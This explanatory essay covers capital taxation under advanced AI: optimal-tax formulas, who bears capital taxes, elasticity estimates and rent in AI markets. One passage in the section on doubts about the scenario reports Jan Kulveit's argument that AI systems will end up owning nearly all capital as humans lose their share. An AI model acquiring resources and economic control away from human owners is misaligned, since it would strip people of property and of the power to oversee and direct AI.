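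Rich families can earn higher returns for two reasons that Trammell and Patel expect to last. Good investment advice costs about the same whether it covers $1 million or $1 billion, and the fastest-growing companies are often private and open only to large investors. Even if everyone had the same opportunities and saving rate, nearly everything would eventually belong to families that invest roughly according to the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Other families would fall behind if they took too little risk and eventually go broke if they took too much.

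### Who owns capital today

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They first put the wealth figure at 0.83, citing a report by the bank UBS, but lowered it after UBS took the report offline. If wages disappeared and every kind of capital became equally productive, the income coefficient would rise to about the wealth coefficient. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

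They expect the actual figure to be higher still, because the assets that gain most from automation have the fewest owners. About half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, which do nothing to help produce chips or robots. Public stocks are a better guide to who would gain:

| US households, ranked by wealth | Share of household-owned public stocks, 2023 |
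|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 from these shares by assuming that everyone within a group owns the same amount. Ownership is also unequal within each group, so the true coefficient is higher. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks.

Private companies, whose shares do not trade on an exchange, have even fewer owners. Trammell and Patel calculate that, outside finance, these companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. Economists mainly attribute the shift to companies whose value lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily assess, as is true of many AI companies. Small investors can indirectly own shares of some of these companies, as Microsoft's shareholders do with OpenAI. AI might also reverse the trend by making such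 companies easier to value. But going public spreads a company's ownership only as widely as stock ownership is already spread.

The United States is more unequal than other rich countries, but wealth is more concentrated than labor income in those countries too. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023), in *Rethinking capital and wealth taxation*, report that the top 1 percent of earners usually receive less than 10 percent of labor income in rich countries, while the richest 1 percent own 25 to 40 percent of wealth. The poorer half of the population owns less than 5 percent of wealth in nearly every country.

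### How concentration and elasticity set the rate

Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva derived a formula that connects ownership to the best tax rate. In Saez and Stantcheva (2018), *A simpler theory of optimal capital taxation*, the rate on the return to capital is

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + e)

Here e is the elasticity of capital supply, and g is the average social value of an extra dollar to capital owners, weighted by how much capital each owns. A dollar shared equally among everyone has a social value of 1.

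Suppose owners receive $100 billion a year and the government raises the tax rate τ by one percentage point. It collects another $1 billion, and society counts the owners' loss as only $g billion. Owners then hold less capital, which reduces revenue by $e·τ/(1 − τ) billion. At the best rate, the net gain of $(1 − g) billion equals this lost revenue, and solving for τ gives the formula.

With g at 0.1, the best tax rate is 64 percent if e is 0.5 and 15 percent if e is 5. To isolate the effect of concentration, suppose the government values a dollar for someone in the richest 1 percent at 0.1 and a dollar for anyone else at slightly more than 1.

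| Share of capital owned by the richest 1% | g | Best rate if e = 0.5 | Best rate if e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (equal ownership) | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 30% (typical of all wealth in rich countries) | 0.74 | 35% | 5% |
| 54% (US public stocks) | 0.52 | 49% | 9% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 64% | 15% |

If everyone owns the same amount of capital, the tax gives back to each person what it takes, so even a small loss of capital makes it pointless. As ownership becomes more concentrated, the best rate rises, whatever the elasticity. But economists disagree so much about the elasticity that it affects the best rate more than the ownership figures do. When g is 0.1, the elasticity of 0.65 that Acemoglu and colleagues assume gives a rate of 58 percent, while the estimates of 6 to 14 that Zwick cites give rates of 13 to 6 percent.

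Judd's optimal tax rate is zero because e is infinite in his model. His capitalists value wealth only for what it will buy, so they hold capital only if it earns 4.17 percent after tax. Saez and Stantcheva assume that people also enjoy having wealth. At a 3 percent return, such a person holds wealth up to the point where owning another dollar is worth 1.17 cents a year to her. The response to a tax is then finite, and the best long-run tax rate is positive.

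The formula describes a steady state, so it is only a rough guide to an economy that grows by accumulating capital, where e rises with the time horizon. In the earlier example of an economy that runs almost entirely on capital, a 25 percent tax on the return leaves the capital stock 43 percent smaller after 30 years than it would be without the tax, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 2. After 100 years the stock is 85 percent smaller, and the elasticity is about 6.5. With g at 0.1, the formula gives a tax rate of 32 percent at 30 years and 12 percent at 100 years.

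Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, because they see hardly any other way to limit inequality. They also argue that governments let people keep much of their income partly to encourage hard work and new businesses, and that this reason would disappear if AI replaced human labor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that somebody, human or AI, would still decide what the robots do, and that a heavy tax would change those decisions.

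### Wealth that buys influence

Supporters of a consumption tax can accept that a founder who spends little pays little tax. The argument from power is that he can use his fortune to gain power without spending it on consumption. Buying a newspaper or a controlling stake in a company is an investment, so a consumption tax does not apply to it.

Piketty and colleagues illustrate how little of their wealth billionaires consume. An average billionaire has about $3 billion and gains $180 million to $210 million a year. Spending $10 million a year would use about 5 percent of that gain. They infer that most billionaires value the power, prestige and influence of wealth at least as much as what it can buy. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says people reasonably fear that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy up the news media. Graham used to say that technology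 billionaires did not do such things, but now says he can no longer claim that of all of them.

Governments have other ways to limit this influence. Saez and Zucman (2019) mention antitrust enforcement, lobbying rules and campaign finance law, but observe that these have historically come and gone together with progressive taxes. That pattern suggests a link but cannot show which caused which. Nobody in this debate has estimated how much influence a given fortune buys, so the argument supports taxing very large fortunes but not any particular rate. The tax must also come before owners control the government, because after that they will not let it tax them.

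The argument from power is also Trammell's main answer to Tom Holden, who urged taxing consumption instead. In a January 2026 addition to the essay, Trammell accepts the efficiency case for a flat consumption tax in an economy that runs on capital alone, but argues that the tax would not stop capital from ending up with very few owners. After a century, the small family spends $2 million a year and the large one $440 million. If neither changes its behavior, a 100 percent consumption tax, with the revenue split equally between them, brings their consumption to $111 million and $330 million. The large family then consumes three times as much as the small one but still owns 436 times as much capital.

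Trammell concludes that people who dislike concentrated wealth for political reasons need a tax that takes a larger share of richer people's wealth over their lifetimes. A progressive consumption tax could do this, but if the government cannot commit to its rates, the rich can wait and spend when rates are low. Taxing capital itself also spreads ownership, and Trammell and Patel think widespread ownership is the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy. Without it, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds, since large pools of capital earn more.

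### Taxing wealth, its return or its inheritance

A broad capital tax can fall on what capital earns or on what it is worth. Piketty and colleagues favor an annual wealth tax for billionaires, because their income is hard to define. In principle, income is consumption plus the change in wealth, but when a philanthropist flies on a private jet, it is hard to say whether he is consuming or running his foundation. The value of his shares is easier to observe. If the shares do not trade on an exchange, he can pay a 1 percent tax by handing over 1 percent of them.

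A wealth tax and an income tax treat investors differently. Suppose two people each own $100 million, and one earns 20 percent from an AI company while the other earns 4 percent. A 2 percent wealth tax takes $2 million from each, which is 10 percent of the first investor's return and half of the second's. An income tax that raises the same total takes $3.3 million from the first and $0.7 million from the second. Piketty and colleagues cite this difference as an argument for the wealth tax, because it favors people who invest well over those who sit on old fortunes. If the 20 percent return is mostly economic rent, however, the income tax is better targeted, because it takes more from the investor who earns that rent. Bastani and Waldenström (2023) similarly object in *Taxing the wealthy* that a wealth tax falls on presumed returns instead of actual ones, and that it can leave fast-growing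 firms and start-ups short of cash. Letting owners pay in shares would ease the cash problem, but Mowshowitz thinks a wealth tax in California would drive founders away even with that option.

How high a wealth tax should be depends on how long fortunes last. If billionaires spend almost nothing, a tax at rate τ leaves a fortune at (1 − τ)^T of its untaxed size after T years, and revenue is highest at a rate of 1/(1 + T). Americans on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest have been there for 15 years on average, which gives a rate of 6.25 percent. Trammell and Patel expect AI to make fortunes last much longer. With an average of 60 years, the rate that raises the most revenue falls to 1.6 percent, because the same fortunes are taxed every year and a higher rate would shrink them too much. This repeated taxation would also make the tax far more effective at reducing concentration. At 5 percent,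 a fortune would be less than a twentieth of its untaxed size after 60 years.

A wealth tax on the rich could not replace today's wage taxes. Private wealth in rich countries is about five times national income. If the richest 1 percent own 30 percent of it, taxing their wealth at an average rate of 1 percent would raise 1.5 percent of national income. In *Billionaire Taxation and Wealth Redistribution* (2025), Piketty calls taxing billionaires a crucial step but says it does not raise enough money on its own. As automation makes capital more valuable, the same tax would raise more.

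Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidize small ones. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they did not live to spend, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than an annual tax does. Piketty and colleagues work out the best rate for people who inherit nothing:

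τ_B = (1 − b) / (1 + e_B)

where b is the average amount these people leave to their own children, as a fraction of the average bequest, and e_B is how strongly bequests respond to the tax. In France and the United States, b is about one half, because many people who inherit nothing save from their wages. If e_B is 0.2, the best rate is 42 percent. In an economy without wages, people who inherited nothing would have little to leave, and b would approach zero. The rate would then be 83 percent.

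Piketty and colleagues also report a simulation by Thomas Blanchet in which a 100 percent inheritance tax reduces the concentration of US wealth about as much as a 3 percent annual wealth tax, because so many of the richest Americans made their own money. Inheritance taxes would reduce concentration more in the economy Trammell and Patel describe, where new fortunes are rare. But Mowshowitz expects that AI advanced enough to replace all workers would also cure aging, in which case few owners would die and leave estates to tax.

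### Doubts about the scenario

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises. He objects to the premises, several of which they do not state, including that humans will stay in control and keep owning most of the capital, and that every legal system will go on respecting property claims of any size. Jan Kulveit, an AI risk researcher, argues in a comment on the essay that AI systems will end up with the capital, because rapid technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital and AIs will know sooner than people which kinds are worth owning. He expects the human share to fall to roughly zero.

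If Kulveit is right, governments would have to tax capital directly, as in Korinek and Lockwood's Stage 2, but the tax would be harder to collect. Trammell and Patel think democracies could survive workers losing their economic power, partly because ordinary people will still be able to do great damage. Kulveit answers that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, so such weapons would give the public little leverage.

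The policy researcher Séb Krier, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, distrusts any forecast that depends on so many assumptions. If eight independent conditions each have an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 17 percent. This is a strong reason not to design a tax today around who will own galaxies, but a weaker objection to taxing capital now, because Saez and Stantcheva's formula uses only present ownership, how strongly capital responds to taxes, and a judgment about how much an extra dollar for a rich person is worth to society. Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also doubts that the economy will reach the endpoint, and asks who would bear the tax on the way there.

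Mowshowitz also objects that inequality may not matter. In the example, the small family's wealth grows fiftyfold in a century, and the faster growth of the large family's wealth does not reduce it. He argues that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort in an economy that rich. A government that only wants to prevent poverty therefore needs a much smaller tax than Trammell and Patel propose. Patel thinks inequality of that size is hard to justify even if everyone is rich. Mowshowitz rejects this view but accepts the argument from power, writing that "sufficient wealth soon becomes power".

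### What the revenue pays for

How much a capital tax reduces inequality depends on how the government spends the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares equal payments to everyone, a subsidy for labor and a subsidy for AI. Suppose a former clerk earns $10,000 a year from odd jobs. An electrician earns $50,000 in wages and $20,000 from ordinary capital. An owner receives $40,000 in wages, $80,000 from ordinary capital and $20,000 from AI software. A 30 percent tax on income from ordinary capital, which here includes chips and robots, raises $30,000.

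| Use of the revenue | Clerk | Electrician | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $10,000 | $70,000 | $140,000 |
| Equal payment to everyone | $20,000 | $74,000 | $126,000 |
| Subsidy in proportion to wages | $13,000 | $79,000 | $128,000 |
| Subsidy in proportion to AI income | $10,000 | $64,000 | $146,000 |

The equal payment doubles the clerk's income. The wage subsidy goes mostly to people who already have good jobs, and the AI subsidy leaves incomes more unequal than they were without the tax. The same difference arises if a government uses a capital tax to help finance data centers.

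*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* adds that equal payments must rise with capital income, or they will become trivial as the economy grows. It also finds that states should tax chips and robots more heavily than AI software. Software can run on any suitable chip, so after full automation hardware is scarcer than software, and software's share of income falls toward zero. A tax on tokens could reduce inequality at first but would later lose its effect.

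A capital tax with equal payments evens out incomes but leaves the owners in control of the capital. The survey therefore favors universal basic capital, which gives everyone a claim on a share of capital income. The claims grow automatically with the capital stock, but people must not be able to sell them, because poorer people would then sell to richer ones and ownership would become concentrated again. Owners also have a lasting reason to lobby for smaller payments under a capital tax, whereas citizens who held the claims themselves would have a reason to defend them. If the purpose of the tax is to limit the power of large owners, the government would do better to spend part of the revenue on shares for everyone than to pay it all out in cash.

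## How closely AI substitutes for workers, and who would pay the tax

Universal basic capital and equal payments both need revenue, but a clerk gains nothing if the tax that funds them cuts her pay by as much as she receives. Economists disagree about whether a capital tax would cut pay that much, even when they agree about the technology. Trammell and Patel want to tax capital because they expect firms to find it easy to replace people with machines. Albrecht accepts that this may happen and concludes that workers would pay the tax.

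The dispute involves two elasticities. Albrecht represents the elasticity of substitution, σ, with a demand curve for capital, and the elasticity of capital supply with a supply curve. A high σ makes the demand curve flat, because firms can absorb much more capital before its return falls far. Patient savers who insist on a fixed return make the supply curve flat.

### If savers insist on their return

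Suppose firms pay $35 of every $100 of output to owners of capital and $65 to workers, and competition leaves no further profit. Savers will accept only the after-tax return they had before, so a new tax raises what firms pay for capital, say by 1 percent. The capital behind $100 of output now costs $35.35. That leaves $64.65 for the workers, or 0.54 percent less. In general,

change in wages = −(s_K / s_L) × rise in the cost of capital

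where s_K and s_L are the capital and labor shares and the changes are in percent. Wages fall because savers let the capital stock shrink, which leaves each worker with less equipment.

Capital has become 1 percent more expensive and labor 0.54 percent cheaper, so their relative price has moved by 1.54 percent, which is 1 / s_L. Firms respond by using σ times that much less capital per worker:

change in the capital stock = −(σ / s_L) × rise in the cost of capital

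| Effect of a 1% rise in the cost of capital | Capital share 35% | Capital share 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | −0.54% | −2.33% |
| Capital stock if σ is 0.6 | −0.9% | −2.0% |
| Capital stock if σ is 2 | −3.1% | −6.7% |
| Wages lost per $100 of output | $0.35 | $0.70 |
| Tax collected per $100 of output, before capital shrinks | $0.35 | $0.70 |

In Albrecht's summary, capital escapes the tax and labor pays it. A worldwide tax would not change this, because savers who cannot avoid the tax by moving their money can still avoid it by saving less.

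He adds that a high σ makes workers lose more, because firms shed more capital. Under the formulas, firms do shed more capital, but workers do not lose more, because σ does not appear in the formula for wages. With larger taxes, workers lose slightly less when σ is high, because firms can avoid more of the extra cost. If capital's share starts at 35 percent and the cost of capital rises by 20 percent, wages fall by 9.9 percent with σ at 0.6 and by 8.2 percent with σ at 2. A high σ still hurts workers by letting capital's share grow as capital accumulates, which moves the economy toward the table's right-hand column, and by reducing the revenue that could compensate them.

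### Wages lost for each dollar of revenue

The table's last two rows match because workers lose exactly the extra amount firms pay for capital, which the government collects as tax. *Note on corporate tax algebra* (Lorenzoni 2017) proves this for a small tax per unit of capital. If the government gives workers all the revenue from such a tax, they are no better or worse off than before. They gain only if owners bear part of the tax.

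A tax that already exists makes the comparison worse for workers. During the 2017 debate over cutting the US corporate tax, Mankiw (2017) asked readers of his blog how much a cut would raise wages in an economy where savers require a fixed return, and Cochrane (2017) published the algebra. With a tax rate of one third, each dollar of revenue that the government gives up at the current capital stock raises wages by $1.50. The new investment also brings in some tax, so wages rise by $2 for each dollar the government actually loses. Lorenzoni traces the $1.50 to the form of the tax. A tax on the return collects more per machine as capital becomes scarcer and its return rises, so revenue at the current capital stock understates the eventual tax.

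Cochrane's $2 assumes that σ is one. For other values, the wages lost for each extra dollar of revenue are

1 / (1 − t·σ / s_L)

where t is the fraction of the cost of capital that already goes to the tax. Suppose t is 10 percent:

| | Labor share 65% | Labor share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.6 | $1.10 | $1.25 |
| σ = 2 | $1.44 | $3.00 |

In the bottom right cell, raising t above 15 percent would bring in no additional revenue. If savers do insist on a fixed return, close substitution makes a capital tax a very poor way to help workers who still live on wages.

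This result is weaker for AI hardware because it depreciates quickly. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge hardware loses about 30 percent of its value each year, mostly because better models replace it. If investors require 5 percent after tax, firms pay $35 a year to use $100 of chips. A 30 percent tax on the net return raises that by $2.14, or 6 percent. For $100 of office space that loses 3 percent of its value a year, the same tax raises the annual cost from $8 to $10.14, or 27 percent. So t is about 6 percent for the chips and 21 percent for the office, and the tax on chips erodes its own revenue much less. But the stock of chips could also shrink sooner. If owners stopped reinvesting, the chips would lose half their value in about two years and the office in about 23.

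### If savers accept a lower return

Albrecht calls the flat supply curve for capital a reasonable benchmark, not a deep truth. The curve would slope upward if each additional data center cost more to build than the last. It could slope downward if people became more patient as they got richer, and a capital tax would then hurt workers even more.

When the supply elasticity, e, is finite, owners accept a somewhat lower return and firms pay a somewhat higher one. Workers' part of a small tax is then

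e / (e + σ / s_L)

The table sets e at 0.65, as Acemoglu and colleagues assume, and at 6, the lowest of the estimates Zwick cites against them.

| Part of a small capital tax that workers bear | σ = 0.6, labor share 65% | σ = 2, labor share 65% | σ = 2, labor share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.65 | 41% | 17% | 9% |
| e = 6 | 87% | 66% | 47% |
| e infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Closer substitution now shifts the burden toward owners. When firms can easily do without extra capital, owners who try to charge more for it lose customers, so they accept less. Workers who receive the revenue from a small first tax therefore gain, and they gain more when σ is high. The gain shrinks as e rises and disappears when e is infinite. The best tax rate in Saez and Stantcheva's formula also falls as e rises.

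Albrecht argues that Trammell and Patel contradict themselves, because capital that accumulates explosively must be in elastic supply, and the tax then falls on workers. But the contradiction is less clear given his own list of four things "robots building robots" could mean. Two of them, easier substitution for labor and fewer bottlenecks in energy and materials, flatten the demand curve and push the tax toward owners. The other two, cheaper replication and easier relocation of machines, lower or flatten the supply curve, which can push the tax toward workers. AI could bring all four changes, so who pays depends on which happen faster.

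### Clerks and everybody else

The calculations so far treat all workers as one group and all capital as another. An AI agent may closely substitute for a claims clerk while making other workers more productive.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* shows that AI can lower labor's share of income while raising wages. In its model, AI and workers together perform tasks, and ordinary capital supports them. Adding AI lowers labor's share once σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers, exceeds 1, but it lowers wages only when σ exceeds about 3. With the paper's main values, including a σ of 2, adding 10 percent more AI lowers the labor share by about 1 percent and raises wages by about 0.35 percent. At a σ of 5, wages would fall by about 0.3 percent. These figures assume that the stock of ordinary capital stays fixed. If it grew until its return fell back to its original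 level, more AI would raise the average wage at any finite σ.

In that range, a tax on AI capital raises labor's share of income but leaves workers poorer. A government that judged the tax by labor's share would wrongly conclude that it was helping workers.

The average effect on workers also hides gains for those who compete with AI, such as clerks. Suppose competition with AI agents holds a clerk's wage at the cost of an agent, $20,000 a year, and savers require a fixed after-tax return. A tax that raises the agent's cost by 5 percent then raises the clerk's pay to $21,000. But workers as a group still lose as much as the government collects. If it collects $10 billion and a million clerks gain $1,000 each, other workers lose $11 billion. Supporters of an automation tax want this redistribution to clerks, but the electricians, nurses and actuaries who use AI at work pay for it.

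*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* adds a reason why not all workers would necessarily end up in the clerks' position. If people must still do some essential tasks, workers crowd into those tasks and their work becomes the bottleneck. AI's share of income rises at first and then shrinks toward zero, while labor's share recovers. Capital's share approaches 100 percent only if AI can do every essential task, so wages would still matter even if AI closely substituted for workers in most jobs.

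### When the economy no longer needs workers

Albrecht doubts that capital's share of income will ever reach 100 percent. Unless capital and labor are perfect substitutes, that would require capital to accumulate forever, which would happen only if each additional machine always earned more than savers require. If machines depreciate by 30 percent a year and savers want a 3 percent return, each new machine would have to earn more than 33 percent a year, no matter how many already existed. He thinks the share could instead stop at 50, 60 or even 70 percent, in which case wages would still matter and a capital tax would still lower them.

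If machines did clear that hurdle forever, output would eventually be proportional to capital. The return before tax would then stay the same however much capital there was. Savers could not raise it by making capital scarcer, so owners would bear the tax through a lower return. Society would pay through slower growth:

g = ((1 − τ)·(A − δ) − ρ) / θ

Here g is the yearly growth rate of output, capital and consumption. A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, δ is the fraction of capital that wears out or becomes outdated each year, and τ is the tax rate on the net return, A − δ. People discount the future at rate ρ, and θ, the inverse of the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Consumption grows faster when the after-tax return exceeds ρ by more, because people then gain more by postponing consumption.

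With θ at 1, a net return of 10 percent and ρ at 3 percent, the economy grows by 7 percent a year without a tax. A 30 percent tax on that return leaves savers with 7 percent, and growth falls to 4 percent. After 30 years, the economy is less than half as large as it would have been. With θ at 2, the same tax cuts growth from 3.5 to 2 percent.

People without capital have no wages to lose and can still gain from the tax. Suppose a few owners hold all the capital and the government pays the tax revenue to everyone else. When θ is 1, owners spend 3 percent of their wealth each year, whatever the tax rate. The table shows how much everyone else receives per $100 of initial capital.

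| Tax on the net return | Growth per year | Payment in the first year | Payment after 30 years | Payment after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | 6% | $1.00 | $5.70 | $33.00 |
| 30% | 4% | $3.00 | $9.70 | $31.60 |
| 60% | 1% | $6.00 | $8.10 | $10.90 |

The best row for recipients depends on how patient they are. If they discount the future at 3 percent, as the owners do, their best tax rate is 30 percent of the return. If they discount it at 1 percent, the best rate is 10 percent, and at 6 percent it is 60 percent. In each case the tax takes a share of the capital equal to the recipients' discount rate. Straub and Werning, and Korinek and Lockwood, reached the same result for owners who save a fixed share of their wealth.

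The gain also depends on who receives the money. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, the payments would only return what the tax took, and growth would be slower. Trammell and Patel note that a government could offset part of the fall in saving by subsidizing capital accumulation by the poor, but they doubt it could offset all of it, because the rich tend to earn higher returns. They also point out that taxing capital more heavily than labor now encourages people to invest too much in education and too little in machines. This distortion would disappear in an economy without human work, but they expect the slower growth to matter more.

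### Estimates of σ come from older machines

Most economists put σ below one. Knoblach and colleagues reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 and concluded that the long-run value for the US economy lies between 0.45 and 0.87. Oberfield and Raval (2021) used data on individual factories to estimate a value of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole. Trammell and Patel, who cite both, add that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as expected if σ is below one.

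These estimates describe how firms responded when lathes, trucks and computers became cheaper or more expensive relative to workers. An AI agent may need no operator, so a low σ for lathes is weak evidence about the σ for agents. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, makes the same point and reports that there are no direct estimates for AI in Latin America. It therefore tries values from 0.8, where AI and labor are complements, to 1.6, where they are substitutes.

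Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, treat AI as a separate input to the US economy. They estimate a σ of about 0.89 between AI capital and a bundle of college-educated workers and equipment, which makes AI a mild complement. AI's weight in that bundle is 2.4 percent. They calculate that the US stock of AI capital, adjusted for quality, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, when it was worth less than 5 percent of the value of the country's structures.

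Luduvice and Pinheiro's estimate is indirect because the data series on AI chips is too short, so they use spending on computers and related equipment instead. That spending comes mostly from years when firms bought servers for databases and email, so the estimate cannot show how firms respond to AI agents. They also assume that AI combines directly only with college-educated workers, which rules out AI replacing a clerk without a degree.

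Their tax experiments still show who pays when AI is a complement. The revenue-maximizing tax on AI income is 92 percent of the net return. It shrinks the AI capital stock by 63 percent and output by 1.8 percent, but raises transfers only from 2.9 to 3.4 percent of the average worker's income because AI capital is still a small tax base.

| Change in lifetime welfare | Tax alone | AI price halves, no new tax | AI price halves, with the tax |
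|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without a degree | +0.38% | +0.22% | +1.05% |
| Workers with a degree | −2.24% | +1.46% | −0.42% |
| Entrepreneurs, who own the capital | −0.74% | −0.20% | −0.71% |
| Population average | −0.63% | +0.62% | +0.40% |

College-educated workers lose about three times as much as the owners, because they lose both wages and their share of capital income. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the tax, which moves money to workers without a degree but lowers the average gain across the whole population from 0.62 to 0.40 percent. Luduvice and Pinheiro emphasize that the tax becomes beneficial on average once AI is cheaper, but that comparison also includes the effect of cheaper AI.

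AI companies offer a closer look at people and AI doing the same work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between the computing power these companies use for research and their research staff. When computing power is measured by its total, σ is 2.6, which makes the two close substitutes. The same data give a σ of about zero, meaning that neither can replace the other, when computing power is measured by the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models. Until economists settle how to measure AI as an input, the evidence cannot rule out either side's assumption.

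### Wages and jobs so far

The U.S. labor share has now fallen further than the older international figures indicated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 52.8 percent of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that covers businesses outside farming and goes back to 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). On a broader measure, workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

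At a labor share of 52.8 percent, Albrecht's formula implies that a 1 percent rise in the cost of capital would lower wages by 0.9 percent, compared with 0.54 percent at a share of 65 percent. The fall in labor's share does not show that σ is above one, since higher profit margins would also lower the share. Both measures of the share are gross, so they count money spent on replacing outdated chips as capital's income. Buying more short-lived equipment therefore lowers the gross labor share even if the equipment's owners are no richer.

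Studies of AI's effect on employment have reached different conclusions. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. They also cite Aghion and colleagues, who found that firms adopting AI increased their total employment, even in occupations that researchers had expected AI to displace. Both findings can be true if adopting firms take business from others and hire fewer beginners.

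Althoff and Reichardt (2026) look further ahead in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, using a model in which capital and labor are perfect substitutes (σ is infinite) in any task that AI can automate. Average wages still rise by 28 percent in their scenario of moderate AI progress, because workers move to the remaining tasks and become more productive in them. Employment shrinks in office jobs such as financial clerk. The gap between high and low wages narrows by 24 percent, mainly because AI makes difficult tasks simple enough for less skilled people. But the average wage gain falls to 0.3 percent when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of learning to use AI. These predictions depend heavily on language models' ratings of what AI can do in each task. Still, the model shows that wages can rise even when AI substitutes perfectly for workers within tasks. In that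 case, a tax that slowed the spread of AI would cost workers some of that gain.

### Who has paid corporate taxes

Studies of actual tax changes bear on Albrecht's claim more directly because they show how pay responds. Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016) used changes in state corporate taxes in the United States to estimate that firm owners bear about 40 percent of the tax, workers 30 to 35 percent and landowners 25 to 30 percent. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018) studied 6,800 changes in local business tax rates in Germany over 20 years and concluded that workers bear about half of the tax, and that low-skilled, young and female employees lose the most.

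Capital can leave a town or state far more easily than it can leave the world economy, so Albrecht's flat supply curve should fit best in towns and states. Even there, owners paid a substantial part of the tax. Local taxes are an imperfect comparison, though, because workers can also move away, which shifts some of the tax to landowners, and because corporate taxes fall partly on rent. Owners cannot pass on the tax on rent, so the studies probably understate how much of a tax on the normal return alone would reach workers.

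Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick (2024) found that the 2017 US federal tax cut raised corporate investment by about 11 percent, but estimated the long-run gain in pay at less than $1,000 a year per worker, well below what the tax cut's supporters had promised. Cheaper capital led to more capital, as Albrecht's argument requires, but workers received only a modest part of the benefit.

Denmark cut its heavy tax on large fortunes from 1989 and abolished it in 1997. Jakobsen and colleagues (2020) compared families that the reform affected differently and found that those who gained more from it accumulated more wealth, with the largest effects among the richest. They then used a model to project the response over a lifetime and found a large long-run elasticity among the richest. Estimates from the first few years after a reform, such as those behind Acemoglu and colleagues' 0.65, may therefore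 understate e for the people who would own most AI capital.

However, a country's capital stock can differ from its residents' wealth. If Danish families save less, foreign investors can finance Danish firms instead, and wages need not fall. A tax on residents' wealth can therefore reduce large fortunes with little effect on the machines that workers use, while a tax on the machines raises their cost whoever owns them.

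## How much of the return to AI is rent

A capital tax lowers wages when savers respond by holding less capital, but a tax that takes only rent doesn't, because investors would have built the same machines for a smaller return. Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily while sparing machines, and people who want to tax capital broadly have no reason to object. If most of AI's return is rent, a government can raise a great deal from AI companies without cutting anyone's pay. If little of it is rent, most of the revenue has to come from taxes with the drawbacks described in earlier sections.

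### Where AI companies could earn rent

Chips are the clearest candidate for a source of rent in AI. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra put Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors that train and run AI models at 92 to 98 percent, according to the wiki article *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*. A large share does not prove market power, however. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in its review of research on concentration, points out that a firm may dominate because it is more efficient, and that its share depends on how broadly one defines the market.

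Scarce sites and power connections can also earn rent. A builder who would otherwise wait years for power will pay more for land that already has a grid connection. The land is in fixed supply, so what its location adds to the price is rent. The supply of connections isn't fixed in the same way, because utilities can build more lines and companies can install generators, and today's high prices encourage them to do so. Korinek and Lockwood warn against mistaking such assets for fixed ones. They give the example of rare earth deposits, whose known supply is fixed today but may grow if companies invest in exploration.

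A quasi-rent is a return that an owner needed in order to invest in an asset but does not need in order to keep using it. Computing capacity seems to earn one now. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, at prices "significantly" above those in its multi-year contracts. *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that shortages of packaging and memory held back Intel's shipments. Owners of spare capacity profited, and the premium encourages others to build more.

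Companies that do not sell AI can earn rent from unique data. An insurer with thirty years of claims records could train an agent that no rival can match. It collected the records to sell insurance, so a tax on the income they now produce would not have stopped it from collecting them. A tax limited to AI companies would miss this rent.

AI providers can earn rent because training a model costs the same however many customers use it. Suppose training a model that stays competitive for a year costs $1 billion, and customers buy a billion batches of a million tokens that year, each costing $1 to run. A single provider's average cost is $2 a batch. If four providers split the market evenly, each pays for its own training, and the average cost is $5. The single provider could charge $4, a price at which none of the four would break even, and earn $2 billion a year in rent.

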